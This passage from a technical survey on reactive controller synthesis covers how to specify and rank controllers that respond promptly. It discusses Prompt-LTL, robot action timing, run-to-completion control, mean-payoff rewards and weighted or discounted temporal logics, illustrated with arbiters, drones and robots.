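- G(i → o): o is on whenever i is on.
- i W ¬o: if i ever goes off, o goes off at that step or earlier.
- F G o: from some step on, o stays on for ever.

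The first two formulas force o to turn off at exactly the first step at which i is off. A two-state machine can do this and keep o on at all other steps, which also satisfies the third formula. But the environment controls when i turns off, so there is no bound k on the time before o stays on permanently. The machine repeats a state while it waits, but the environment can't violate the specification by keeping i on forever, because o would then stay on forever too.

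### Deadlines in steps

The obvious remedy is to replace F g with a deadline, usually written F≤k g. This formula abbreviates g ∨ X(g ∨ X(g ∨ …)) with k nested X operators, so it adds nothing new to the logic. A missed deadline happens at a definite step, so the requirement becomes a safety property.

Kupferman and colleagues point out that the engineer has to know k in advance, although it may depend on a system that nobody has built yet. A large k also makes the automaton for the formula very large. In their 2009 paper on quantitative objectives, Bloem and colleagues add that a fixed deadline is not robust, because it depends on the number of clients and the length of a step. For example, if all clients ask at once and the arbiter can serve one per step, a deadline of four steps is achievable for five clients, but adding a sixth makes the specification unrealizable.

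The dependence on step length is a practical problem in factories. *G4LTL-ST* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that generates programs for industrial controllers, which read inputs and update outputs in a regular cycle. One specification in the paper requires a warning light to stay on for 10 seconds after an error. With a 50-millisecond cycle, the formula needs up to 200 nested X operators. On a machine with a 10-millisecond cycle, the same formula would keep the light on for only two seconds.

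Their tool avoids counting by using a timer. The controller gets an extra output that starts the timer and an extra input that signals when it has expired. The light must stay on until that signal arrives, and the specification assumes only that a started timer eventually expires. The formula is short, but it no longer contains the number 10. This is harmless for a minimum duration, because the real timer supplies the ten seconds when the program runs. It would be a serious problem for a maximum duration, because the synthesis algorithm must allow for the timer expiring at the next step, which would leave a controller that had to respond before then almost no time. Cheng and colleagues suggest refining the assumption when this happens. For instance, if the environment can defeat the controller only by letting the timer expire after two steps, the tool can add an assumption that the timer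 runs longer.

Even a well-chosen deadline does not favour early responses over late ones that still meet it. Bloem and colleagues use the formula G(r → g ∨ X g), which requires a grant in the same step as the request or the next one. Of their three machines that satisfy it, one grants continuously, one grants each request immediately, and one delays its grant whenever the formula allows. To favour the second machine, the specification needs a criterion other than a deadline, such as a numerical reward for quick grants.

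### Prompt-LTL: demanding a bound without naming it

Kupferman and colleagues extend LTL to Prompt-LTL by adding the operator Fₚ ("promptly eventually"), for engineers who want a bound on the wait but do not know what it should be. For a given k, Fₚ q holds at a step if q holds at that step or within the next k steps. A controller satisfies a Prompt-LTL formula if there is a single k for which the formula holds on every run the controller can produce. In the example with i and o, every run reaches a step from which o stays on, but for each k there is a run that takes more than k steps to get there. The specification is therefore realizable with F but not with Fₚ.

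Prompt-LTL is a special case of parametric LTL, which Alur and colleagues introduced earlier. In parametric LTL, an engineer can attach variables to F and G as upper or lower time limits, then ask whether some values of the variables make the system satisfy the formula. No variable may serve as both an upper and a lower limit, since that would make the question undecidable. Kupferman and colleagues keep only the upper limits on F. They consider the practical use of the other combinations debatable, and leaving them out gives a much simpler model-checking algorithm and a solution to the synthesis problem.

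The synthesis method turns a Prompt-LTL formula into an ordinary LTL formula by what they call the alternating-colour technique. The controller gets an extra output c, which colours each step green when it is true and red when it is false. A block is a maximal stretch of steps of one colour. The method then makes two changes to the specification:

- It adds GF c ∧ GF ¬c, so the colour must keep changing forever.
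- It replaces every Fₚ q with (c → (c U (¬c U q))) ∧ (¬c → (¬c U (c U q))). This requires q to hold in the current block, in the next block, or at the first step after that.

If a controller satisfies the original formula with bound k, it can change colour every k steps, and every required event then happens in time. The converse is less obvious, because the new formula requires each block to end but does not limit its length. The repeated-state argument again gives a limit. In a machine with n states, a block of more than n + 1 steps would contain a repeated state, and the environment could repeat the inputs between the two occurrences so that the colour never changed again. Every block therefore has at most n + 1 steps, and every required event happens within 2n + 2 steps. The argument works even where the earlier one failed, because the specification requires the colour changes unconditionally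 and the controller makes them itself.

In the example with i and o, the environment can keep i on until the colour has changed twice and then turn it off. By then, o should already have been on permanently. The controller cannot avoid this by keeping the same colour, because that violates the first addition.

The translation adds only a linear number of subformulas, so synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete, as for LTL. Model checking remains PSPACE-complete.

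Replacing F with Fₚ does not help with either arbiter. For the plain formula G(r → F g), it changes nothing, because every finite controller already has a bound on its response time. For the arbiter with a lockable bus, it makes the specification unrealizable, because the environment can lock the bus for longer than any k the controller aims for. The engineer would want to assume that the environment is prompt as well, but Prompt-LTL cannot express this as the left side of an implication, because it cannot negate Fₚ. Kupferman and colleagues solve the corresponding model-checking problem, which is to decide whether, for each bound on the environment's delays, there is some bound on the system's. They use two independent colourings, one for each side.

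A bound on the waiting time can still be very large. Kupferman and colleagues describe formulas that require an n-bit counter to reach its highest value. The formulas grow linearly with n, but the smallest possible bound grows exponentially. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) uses the colour technique to look for a controller with a nearly optimal bound. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) extends promptness to systems of several processes. *Prompt Delay* (2016) extends it to controllers that can look ahead at part of the input before they respond, and gives a triply exponential algorithm for them. A controller with the best possible bound may still be slow most of the time, because the bound limits only the longest wait and the controller can make every request wait that long.

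### Actions that take time

All these bounds are measured in steps. In robotics, one step of the synthesized controller may last as long as it takes a robot to cross a building, so even a response within the same step can come late.

*Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control* (Raman, Piterman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a late response by a robot that moves between two adjacent rooms. The robot starts in room 1 with its camera off. It must turn the camera on in the same step that it sees a person, keep it on from then on, and visit room 2 infinitely often. If a person appears at the start, the synthesized controller moves directly to a state in which the robot is in room 2 and the camera is on. The formula treats both the walk and turning on the camera as instantaneous, so in the model the robot responds immediately. But the original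 method of running such controllers finished the walk before carrying out other actions, so the camera came on only when the robot reached room 2.

Raman, Finucane and Kress-Gazit (2012), in *Temporal Logic Robot Mission Planning for Slow and Fast Actions*, start both actions at once instead. The camera then comes on promptly, but for most of the walk the robot is in room 1 with its camera on. The synthesized machine does not contain this state, and nobody has checked it. If the specification forbids using the camera in room 1, the robot violates this requirement.

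The revised synthesis algorithm therefore distinguishes slow actions (movement) from fast ones (everything else). It allows a step that changes both kinds only if the intermediate state, where the fast actions have finished and the slow ones have not, is also safe. With the camera banned in room 1, the older method would have returned a controller, but the revised algorithm reports that the specification is unrealizable, because a person may appear while the robot is still in that room.

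Allowing only one action per step would also avoid unchecked states, but it can make reasonable tasks impossible. In the 2012 version of the example, the camera must be on exactly when the robot sees a person. If a person appears and disappears at alternate steps, the robot has to switch the camera on or off at every step and can never walk.

The slow-and-fast method assumes that the environment stays the same during a step, and the robot ignores any change while it is walking. The method also handles only two speeds. The number of checks needed to cover every order in which several actions might finish grows factorially with the number of actions.

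A later method, which the 2015 article describes in full, allows each action to take any finite time. It changes the encoding as follows:

- An output now means that the robot has started an action, for example turning on the camera or heading for room 2. A new input reports that the action has finished.
- Goals refer to the new inputs, so the robot has to arrive in room 2 infinitely often, and setting off is not enough.
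- Safety assumptions describe how actions progress. A robot in room 1 that is heading for room 2 will be in one of these two rooms at the next step.
- A fairness assumption for each action states that, infinitely often, either the action is complete or the controller has changed its mind about it.

Because of the clause about changing its mind, a robot that keeps starting and cancelling an action does not break this assumption. It must therefore still meet its goals.

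Raman and colleagues compare the three methods on a larger task, in which a robot has to reach a goal through a series of rooms without entering a room that shows a stop sign. At three points it can choose between two rooms, either of which may show a stop sign, though never both at once.

| Method | Outcome | Synthesis time | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous actions | The robot can get stuck at the start, turning round each time the sign moves | 0.12 s | 98 |
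| Slow and fast actions | The robot ignores a sign that appears during its walk and enters the room | 0.14 s | 98 |
| Arbitrary durations | The specification is unrealizable until the engineer adds an assumption about the signs | 2.18 s | 552 |

With instantaneous actions, the controller is correct in the model because the robot always reaches the open room before the sign can move. A real robot can walk back and forth forever. The error is in the model of the world, not in a weak formula, but the behaviour looks the same as that of a controller that postpones its task forever. The third method exposes the mistake before anyone builds the robot. To make the task realizable, the engineer can assume that no sign appears in a room while the robot is on its way there. The longer synthesis time is acceptable at this size, but the method adds an input for each action, and each input can double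 the number of situations the algorithm must consider.

The encoding still contains no durations. The robot's arrival depends on a liveness assumption, so the specification is correct for a walk of any length but cannot guarantee that the robot will arrive within a minute.

### When one side never gets a turn

In the models so far, the environment and the controller both act at every step. The control of discrete event systems instead treats a run as a sequence of single events, each produced by either the environment or the controller. When both can act, the environment decides which goes next. It can therefore postpone the controller's response forever by always producing another event first.

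*Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (Abd Alrahman, Braberman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drone that must photograph two locations. It may land only after photographing both or after a critical battery alert, and it must land infinitely often. A low-battery alert requires it to switch to economy mode before doing almost anything else, and a critical alert requires it to land. No controller can guarantee these requirements, because the environment can send battery alerts without end and never let the drone act.

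An engineer might fix this by assuming at most one alert of each kind between two commands to fly somewhere. Synthesis then succeeds, but the drone takes off and hovers until its battery runs down. Because it never flies anywhere, the environment can never report an arrival, and the only events left are the two alerts. The critical alert must therefore come, and the drone may then land without taking a picture. A better assumption, which is easy to confuse with the first, allows the alerts only after a command to fly, when the environment could also report an arrival.

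Run-to-completion control replaces such assumptions with a rule about turns. The controller may hold back the environment's events while it finishes a sequence of actions. Once it allows any of them, it must allow all that are possible, and it may not interrupt while the environment is acting. Neither side may keep its turn forever. For a goal φ, the controller must satisfy

ψc ∧ (ψe → φ)

Here ψc requires that, infinitely often, either an environment event occurs or the environment has none available. ψe requires the same for the controller's actions, where an action counts as available only if the controller is offering it. Abd Alrahman and colleagues stress that ψc must be outside the implication. If it were inside, a controller could keep its turn forever, which would make the environment violate ψe, and the controller would no longer have to satisfy φ.

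The drone no longer needs a limit on alerts. Hovering also no longer satisfies the specification, because the environment may keep sending low-battery alerts without ever sending a critical one, and then the drone can land only after finishing the survey.

Turns also provide a different kind of deadline. Suppose the next action after a low-battery alert must be economy mode, and the next action after a critical alert must be landing. If both alerts arrive in a row, no action satisfies both rules. Under run-to-completion control, the engineer can instead require each response during the controller's next turn, in which the controller can take both actions. This deadline does not depend on the length of a step or the number of alerts. The turn must end, but it has no maximum length, so the controller may still do other things first.

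The method adds explicit events for each side to hand over its turn, removes the loops in which they only pass the turn back and forth, and then applies standard control. For GR(1) goals, its running time is proportional to the numbers of assumptions and guarantees and to the cube of the number of environment states. The paper supports the approach with proofs and the drone example but does not measure running times.

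The turn rule does not fully protect the environment. A controller can satisfy ψc by infinitely often reaching a point where the environment has nothing to do. It could therefore hold back every event that matters and give up its turn only at such points. Abd Alrahman and colleagues suggest a stronger condition as future work, under which an environment that can act infinitely often must also get to act infinitely often.

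## Ranking correct controllers by long-run average reward

A deadline or a ban on unrequested grants only divides controllers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Quantitative synthesis also ranks the acceptable ones. In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, Bloem and colleagues keep the temporal-logic specification to determine which controllers are correct, and add a reward for each step of a run to rank the correct ones. The synthesis algorithm then looks for a correct controller with the highest rank.

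### Three controllers and three rewards

A mean-payoff automaton reads a run step by step and pays a number at each transition. If the rewards along a run w are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the value of the run is its long-run average:

L(w) = lim inf (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n as n grows

The running average of the rewards in a run may never settle, so the run's value is defined as the lowest level to which the average keeps returning (the lim inf). A machine's value is the infimum of the values of its runs. In a finite machine, repeating a single cycle of transitions forever gives the worst average, so a program can compute the machine's value by finding the cycle with the lowest average reward.

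The main example is the formula G(r → g ∨ X g) from the previous section, with the three machines mentioned there: M₁ grants at every step, M₂ grants exactly when there is a request, and M₃ delays each grant by a step whenever the formula allows. Bloem and colleagues define several reward automata, three of which are useful here:

- "Few grants" pays 0 at every step with a grant and 1 at every other step.
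- "No unnecessary grants" pays 0 for a grant when no request is open, and 1 otherwise.
- "Quick grants" pays 0 at every step at which a request is open and gets no grant, and 1 otherwise.

| Reward | M₁ (always grants) | M₂ (grants on request) | M₃ (delays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few grants | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| No unnecessary grants | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick grants | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the worst input is a request at every step. M₁ and M₂ then grant at every step and earn nothing. M₃ grants at every other step, answering both the current request and the previous one, so it earns 1/2. This reward therefore ranks M₃ highest. It does not distinguish M₁ from M₂, because it treats a grant the same whether or not anyone asked for it.

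In the second row, M₁ does worst on an input with no requests, where every grant is unnecessary. M₂ and M₃ grant only when a request is open, so they earn 1 at every step of every run. This reward excludes M₁, which ignores its inputs, but does not distinguish the prompt machine from the slow one.

Bloem and colleagues introduce "quick grants" for a different example, but the same definition applies to these machines. M₁ and M₂ never let a request wait. When a request arrives at every step, M₃ leaves one waiting at every other step, so its long-run average reward is 1/2.

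Small differences in a reward's definition can change the ranking. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* defines an unnecessary grant as one given at a step without a request. If requests arrive at every other step, each of M₃'s grants comes one step after its request and counts as unnecessary, so M₃'s value falls to 1/2 and only M₂ has value 1. But this definition also penalises an arbiter that receives two simultaneous requests and serves the second client one step later, if that client signalled its request only once.

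"No unnecessary grants" distinguishes between some machines that non-vacuous synthesis treats as equal. A machine that answers each request with a hundred grants is as non-vacuous as any other. Under "no unnecessary grants", if a request arrives every hundred steps, ninety-nine of every hundred grants are unnecessary and the machine's value is at most 1/100. A long-run average is still unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. A machine that gives a thousand unnecessary grants when it starts up and none afterwards has the same value as M₂.

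### Putting one reward before another

An engineer who wants both few unnecessary grants and quick answers has to combine two rewards, for example by adding them. Bloem and colleagues report that adding "few grants" to "no unnecessary grants" favours the slow machine. The table shows why. With a request at every step, M₂ earns 0 + 1 and M₃ earns 1/2 + 1.

The other way is a lexicographic order, which compares machines by the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. The automaton then pays a list of numbers at each step, and the value of a run is a list of averages. For the three machines, the definitions give these results:

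| First reward, then second | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unnecessary grants, quick grants | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1/2) | M₂ |
| Quick grants, no unnecessary grants | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1) | M₂ |
| Few grants, quick grants | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | M₃ |
| Quick grants, few grants | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | M₁ and M₂ |

M₂ ranks first in the first two rows with the rewards in either order, because it achieves the maximum of both. In the last two rows the rewards conflict, so their order determines which controller ranks first. In the third row, M₃ scores higher than M₂ on the first component, so promptness as the second component cannot put M₂ ahead. In the fourth row, the machine that ignores its input ties for first place.

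A lexicographic order can also give one client priority over another. If both clients make requests at every other step, an arbiter that serves client 1 immediately and client 2 one step later has the value (1, 1/2), where the components measure how promptly it answers clients 1 and 2. Serving client 2 first gives (1/2, 1), which ranks lower. Adding the two components instead would treat the clients equally.

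*QUASY* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) presents a tool that performs this kind of synthesis. Given mutual exclusion as the only hard requirement and a ranking of the clients' promptness by priority, the tool returned a controller that always serves the highest-priority client with an open request. If the top-priority client requests the resource at every step, the other client never gets it. The controller is optimal for the stated preferences because no improvement for the second client can make up for any lasting loss to the first. To prevent this, the engineer has to include a response guarantee for each client in the specification itself.

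### How the algorithm finds the best controller

For safety specifications, the algorithm combines the specification automaton with the reward automaton and turns the result into a game by splitting each transition into an input move and an output move, as in ordinary synthesis. The input move has a reward of zero and the output move has twice the transition's reward, so the average per move equals the original average per step. The controller tries to maximise the long-run average and the environment tries to minimise it.

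Bloem and colleagues prove that both sides have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position. If both use such strategies, the play soon repeats a position and then follows the same cycle forever, so its value is the average reward on that cycle. The resulting controller needs to track only its position in the game, so an optimal finite machine always exists.

The algorithm handles a lexicographic order by merging two rewards x and y into one:

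x* = m·x + y, where m = |S|²·Y + 1

|S| is the number of positions and Y is the largest value of the second reward. Rewards are whole numbers and no simple cycle has more than |S| steps. If two cycles have different averages for x, those averages therefore differ by at least 1/|S|². Multiplying by m makes this difference larger than Y, so no difference in the second reward can outweigh it. The same construction extends to longer lists.

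Deciding whether the controller can guarantee a given value is in NP ∩ coNP, so both positive and negative answers have short proofs that are easy to check. With d rewards and |E| moves, computing all the values takes O(|S|²ᵈ⁺³ · |E| · R) steps. R is the product of the largest rewards in each component, so large rewards slow the computation.

Liveness specifications require a game that combines the average reward with the parity condition from the first section. A run that violates the parity condition gets −1, which is worse than any correct run because the rewards are never negative. The controller must both satisfy the condition and maximise the average, and these aims can conflict.

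Bloem and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a game that has two positions, in which only the controller moves. It can stay at the first position and earn 10 per step, but it must visit the second infinitely often. Each round trip takes two steps and earns 10 in total. If the controller stays at the first position for K steps between trips, its average is

(10K + 10) / (K + 2) = 10 − 10 / (K + 2)

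Increasing K raises the average, but no fixed K reaches 10. A strategy that stays for one step, then two, then three, and so on reaches an average of 10 because the trips become increasingly rare. However, it has to count without limit, so no finite machine can implement it.

Optimal strategies for the general game have the same structure. In each round, the controller maximises the reward for a while, plays a strategy in a smaller part of the game, and then visits a position that the parity condition requires. The reward phase gets longer with each round. For any tolerance ε > 0, the algorithm can instead fix the length of this phase and obtain a finite controller whose value is within ε of the best possible. Bloem and colleagues also prove that if any finite controller is optimal, then some controller that depends only on the current position is also optimal. Deciding whether such a controller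 exists is in NP.

### When the best value requires the longest wait

This construction can itself produce degenerate controllers. Bloem and colleagues combine the response formula G(r → F g) with the reward for few grants. A machine that grants every k steps, whatever the requests, is correct and has the value 1 − 1/k:

| Grant every | Value | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.9 | 9 steps |
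| 100 steps | 0.99 | 99 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 0.999 | 999 steps |

For every correct finite machine, there is another with a higher value that answers requests more slowly. These values approach 1, but no finite machine reaches it. As shown in the previous section, a correct machine with n states must answer a request within n steps. If requests arrive at every step, it grants at least once in every n steps, so its value is at most 1 − 1/n. A value of 0.99 therefore requires at least 100 states, which the machine in the table uses only to count the steps until the next grant.

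A controller with unlimited memory can reach the limit by granting only at steps that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). It grants only 21 times up to step 2²⁰ (about a million), and its grants keep getting rarer, so its average approaches 1. A request that arrives just after step 2²⁰ waits about another million steps, and later requests can wait longer. The controller answers every request and achieves the best possible value, but its waiting time has no bound.

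The ε-optimal algorithm returns a finite controller, but a smaller ε brings the controller closer to the optimal reward by making it grant less often, which nobody would want. With ε set to 0.01, the controller grants at most about once in a hundred steps under constant requests.

Bloem and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that it may not be useful to minimise how often something happens when a liveness property also requires it to happen. They suggest minimising only unnecessary grants. M₂ then achieves the maximum value of 1, so a finite optimum exists, but a machine that answers each request after a thousand steps also has the value 1. The engineer still needs the reward for quick grants to distinguish the two machines.

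Their suggestion also works only if the controller can avoid every grant that nobody needs. The client from the second section needs the resource for two steps at a time, so a ban on unrequested grants made that specification unrealizable. With a reward instead of a ban, it stays realizable, because the controller can give the extra grant and accept a lower score. But if each service may require one unnecessary grant, the controller loses less by serving less often. It can collect requests and answer them together every k steps, which loses at most one point every k steps. The value again approaches 1 as k grows, and the best score again requires an endless wait. Placing quick grants first in the lexicographic order prevents this.

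QUASY has produced a similar result from a realistic specification. Chatterjee and colleagues specified a fair arbiter for two clients that keeps its grant signals off by default. Fairness was a liveness requirement, the reward favoured steps without grants, and the tool maximised the reward's expected value for clients that send requests at random. For such specifications, the tool returns two machines. One maximises the reward, which in this case means never issuing grants, and the other serves pending requests. The complete controller uses a counter to switch between them, and it can achieve the maximum reward only if it spends longer and longer periods in the machine that never issues grants.

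### What the worst run leaves out

In the examples so far, except QUASY's fair arbiter, a machine's value is that of its worst run. This extends the usual idea of correctness, under which a single bad run makes a machine incorrect, but it ignores how the machine behaves on all other inputs. Under the reward for few grants, M₁ and M₂ both have the value 0 because they behave identically when a request arrives at every step. But if a request arrives only once in a hundred steps, M₁ still earns 0 while M₂ earns 0.99.

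*Automated synthesis of reliable and efficient systems through game theory* (Randour, 2012) gives an example of how worst-case reasoning affects a controller's choices. A robotic lawnmower must cut the grass infinitely often, take less than 10 time units per action on average, and never run out of battery charge or fuel. The battery and fuel requirements are energy objectives, which require a running total never to fall below zero. In sunny weather the lawnmower can mow slowly, which takes 10 time units and uses no stored energy. It can also mow fast, which takes 2 time units and uses one unit each of charge and fuel. Fast mowing may wake a cat that attacks the lawnmower, and repairs then take 40 time units.

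Randour's controller always mows slowly when it is sunny, because if it mowed fast, the environment could send the cat every time and the lawnmower would never finish. How often a real cat would attack makes no difference. He notes that other controllers may also satisfy the specification, and one that occasionally tried fast mowing might be among them, but the specification does not rank it above the others. Some specifications that combine objectives in this way also need controllers whose memory is exponential in the size of the game.

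### Valuing the average run

*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2010) scores a machine by its average over all runs instead of its worst run. The engineer supplies a Markov chain that gives the probability of each input. The machine's value is the long-run average reward along each run, averaged across runs according to their probability.

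They compare two arbiters for two clients. The first is the familiar machine that alternates its grants regardless of the requests. The second serves whichever client asks and alternates only when both do. The reward at each step is the number of clients not left waiting, so the maximum is 2. If both clients ask at every step, each arbiter leaves one waiting and earns 1 per step. No input gives either arbiter less, so worst-case valuation ranks them equally.

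Now suppose each client asks with probability 1/2 at every step. Under the alternating arbiter, the client whose turn it is never waits, and the other waits if it asks, which happens half the time, so the average reward is 1.5. The responsive arbiter makes a client wait only when both ask at once or when it still has to serve a client from the step before. In the ordinary state, three of the four possible inputs give a reward of 2 and the fourth gives 1, for an average of 1.75. While the arbiter is catching up, the average is 1.5. The arbiter spends two thirds of its time in the ordinary state, so its long-run average reward is 2/3 · 1.75 + 1/3 · 1.5, or about 1.67.

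The average-case method therefore finds the responsive arbiter, which most engineers would prefer. However, this arbiter still grants to client 1 when no client requests a grant, because this reward does not penalise unnecessary grants.

Average-case synthesis can also weaken the guarantee. Chatterjee and colleagues call a machine correct if it satisfies the specification with probability 1. For safety requirements, this is the same as satisfying it on every run, provided every input has a positive probability, but for liveness requirements it is weaker. For example, if requests are random, an arbiter that always serves client 1 first will almost certainly serve client 2 eventually, because client 1 will sometimes not ask. If a real client 1 asks at every step, client 2 waits forever. Chatterjee and colleagues note that one can require correctness on every run instead, but synthesis then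 becomes computationally harder. It is at least as hard as solving parity games, whereas synthesis for correctness with probability 1 takes polynomial time.

Their experiments show that a firm deadline lowers the long-run average reward. They gave each client a different probability of making a request and synthesized controllers, first requiring only mutual exclusion, then also requiring that every request be granted within n steps, where n is the number of clients.

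| Clients | Value without deadline | States | Value with deadline | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.854 | 2 | 1.850 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.368 | 4 | 2.329 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.520 | 8 | 2.366 | 125 |

The deadline reduces the reward very little for two or three clients and by about 6% for four, but it makes the machines much larger. Without a deadline, the controllers use fixed priorities.

A high average reward does not imply acceptable service for each client, even when the engineer's probabilities are correct. Without a deadline, the best value is 2.534 for five clients, and it stays at 2.534 for six and seven. The added clients are the busiest, sending requests with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 at each step. A controller could serve the first five as well as possible and never serve the other two, and its value would still be optimal to three decimal places.

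### Combining a guarantee with a good average

*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) combines the two valuations in an approach called beyond worst-case synthesis. The engineer sets a minimum value that the controller must achieve against every possible environment, and supplies a probabilistic model of the environment's usual behaviour. The method then looks for a controller that guarantees the minimum and has a high enough expected value under the model.

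They illustrate this with a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes and would like the journey to be short on average:

| Plan | Expected time | Always within 60 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the car | 33 minutes | No, because of possible heavy traffic |
| Cycle | 45 minutes | Yes |
| Try the train; after three delays in a row, go home and cycle | about 37.45 minutes | Yes, at most 58 minutes |

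Optimizing only the average means taking the car, which is sometimes late. The last plan is better on average than cycling and keeps the same guarantee. It needs memory to count the delays so far, although the worst-case and average-case problems can each be solved without memory.

For the two arbiters, an engineer could require a worst-case value of at least 1 and an expected value above 1.5. Both arbiters meet the first condition, but only the responsive one meets the second. If the probabilities are wrong, the average may be lower than predicted, but the worst-case guarantee still holds. Methods that rely on probabilities for correctness lack this advantage.

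For mean payoff, the combined decision problem is in NP ∩ coNP, the same class as the worst-case problem alone. The controller may need much more memory, though, and the amount grows with the numerical weights as well as the number of positions. Bruyère and colleagues consider only finite controllers, and show that unlimited memory sometimes gives better results. When the goal is to reach a target with the smallest total weight, as in the commuting example, the worst-case problem can be solved in polynomial time but the combined problem is NP-hard.

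The method also requires the engineer to supply a reward, a minimum and a probabilistic model. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues doubt that one number can express how desirable a system is when it should meet its guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible. They suggest that dominance may be more natural, because it compares controllers against each environment separately and needs no probabilities. However, according to the 2009 paper by Bloem and colleagues, some mean-payoff games have no admissible (undominated) strategy.

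### Tools

QUASY supports both worst-case and average-case synthesis. In worst-case mode, it computes the largest total reward that the controller can force within k steps, divides by k, and increases k until only one possible value remains. In theory this can take up to n³·W steps, where n is the number of positions and W is the largest weight, but Chatterjee and colleagues report that it often converges much earlier.

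The published timings are mostly for average-case mode. Synthesizing a controller took half a second for two clients, 16 seconds for six and 34 seconds for seven. An earlier version of the tool took five minutes for six clients. The number of states in the specification doubles with each client, from 4 for two clients to 128 for seven, and the tool stores every state explicitly.

Liveness requirements further increase the computation needed. Synthesising the fair arbiter described above took about 3 seconds for two clients and 15 for three. These times exclude most of the work, because QUASY takes a deterministic automaton as input and a separate program must build that automaton from the LTL formulas. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this translation as very computationally demanding for several clients.

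*Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Bohy, Bruyère and colleagues, 2012) starts from an LTL formula and attaches weights to the inputs and outputs. It uses a "Safraless" procedure, which avoids Safra's complex construction for making automata deterministic. The controller only has to reach a chosen threshold, not the best possible value. If the reward for few grants has a threshold of 0.9, an arbiter that grants every ten steps is good enough, so the lack of a best finite controller no longer matters. However, the engineer has to choose the threshold, and in this example a higher threshold allows longer waits and, if high enough, requires them.

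*Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) describes an improved version of a tool that helps engineers analyse reward automata but does not synthesize controllers. Planned extensions include discounted sums, which give later rewards less weight, and expressions that combine several mean-payoff automata.

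## Scoring how well a temporal-logic formula is satisfied

In mean-payoff synthesis, a formula determines which controllers are correct and a separate reward automaton ranks them. A formula can do both if its value on a run is a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for better ways of satisfying it. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2016) develops two such logics. One weights alternative ways of satisfying a formula, and the other lowers the value the later a response comes.

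### Weights inside the formula

The first logic, LTL[F], keeps the temporal operators of LTL but lets the engineer combine values with any functions from a chosen set, which the F in the name stands for. The most useful ones are:

| Formula | Value at a step |
|---|---|
| p (a signal) | 1 if p is on, 0 if it is off |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two values |
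| φ → ψ | the higher of 1 − φ and ψ |
| λ·φ | the value of φ, scaled down by a constant λ |
| λ·φ + (1 − λ)·ψ | a weighted average |
| X φ | the value of φ at the next step |
| F φ | the highest value of φ from this step on |
| G φ | the lowest value of φ from this step on |

Without the scaling and averaging rows, every value is 0 or 1 and the logic is ordinary LTL. A controller's value is the value of its worst run.

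One example is the formula G(r → (g ∨ ¾·X g)), which gives a score of 1 for an immediate grant and 3/4 for a grant one step later. Of the three machines in the previous section, the one that always grants and the one that grants on request both score 1, and the one that delays scores 3/4.

A formula of length n has at most 2ⁿ possible values, so there is always a best achievable value, and some finite controller achieves it. This removes one fault of mean-payoff synthesis, where a controller could keep improving its average by serving requests less and less often.

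For any threshold v, some ordinary LTL formula holds on exactly the runs with a value of at least v, although it may be exponentially longer than the original. A threshold therefore cannot require that some particular kind of run exists, which is what non-vacuous synthesis needed. Almagor and colleagues suggest using weights to flag vacuous satisfaction during verification. Their formula G((⅓·¬r) ∨ F g) has the value 1/3 on a run that satisfies the response requirement only because requests eventually stop. In verification, engineers can use this low value as a sign that the system may have passed for the wrong reason. As a synthesis objective, the same formula would favour the wrong arbiter. A machine that grants only on request issues no grants if no requests arrive, so its value is 1/3, while a machine that grants forever has the value 1.

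### Discounting late responses

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) adds versions of "until" and "eventually" whose value falls with time. The engineer chooses a strictly decreasing discounting function η that tends to 0, such as 0.9ⁱ or 1/(i + 1). The value of the discounted φ U ψ is the maximum, over all steps i, of the smallest of these numbers: η(i) times the value of ψ at step i, and η(j) times the value of φ at each earlier step j. For the discounted "eventually g", written Fᵈ g below, this reduces to η(i), where i is the number of steps until the next grant. If no grant ever comes, the value is 0.

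Under G(r → Fᵈ g) with a discount of 0.9 per step, a step without a request r has the value 1, and a request that waits i steps for a grant g has the value 0.9ⁱ. G takes the lowest of these values, so a machine whose longest wait is three steps scores 0.9³ = 0.729, whether every request waits that long or only one does. A machine that issues a grant at every step scores 1.

A positive score implies a bound on the waiting time, as in Prompt-LTL. A threshold of 0.5 allows a wait of at most six steps, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. For this formula, a threshold therefore sets a deadline, but maximising the score also favours controllers that respond before the deadline.

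To penalise needless grants, an engineer can add the ban from the section on unrequested grants, N = (¬g W r) ∧ G(g → X(¬g W r)), which has the value 1 if every grant follows a new request and 0 otherwise. The table shows two ways to combine N with the response score. The first averages the two values. The second softens the ban to ½·N + ½, which is ½ when the ban is broken, and takes the lower of this value and the response score.

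| Machine | G(r → Fᵈ g) | N | Average | Lower value, with N softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants at every step | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grants on request, at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grants on request, up to three steps late | 0.729 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.729 |
| Grants every fourth step, whether or not anyone asks | 0.729 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

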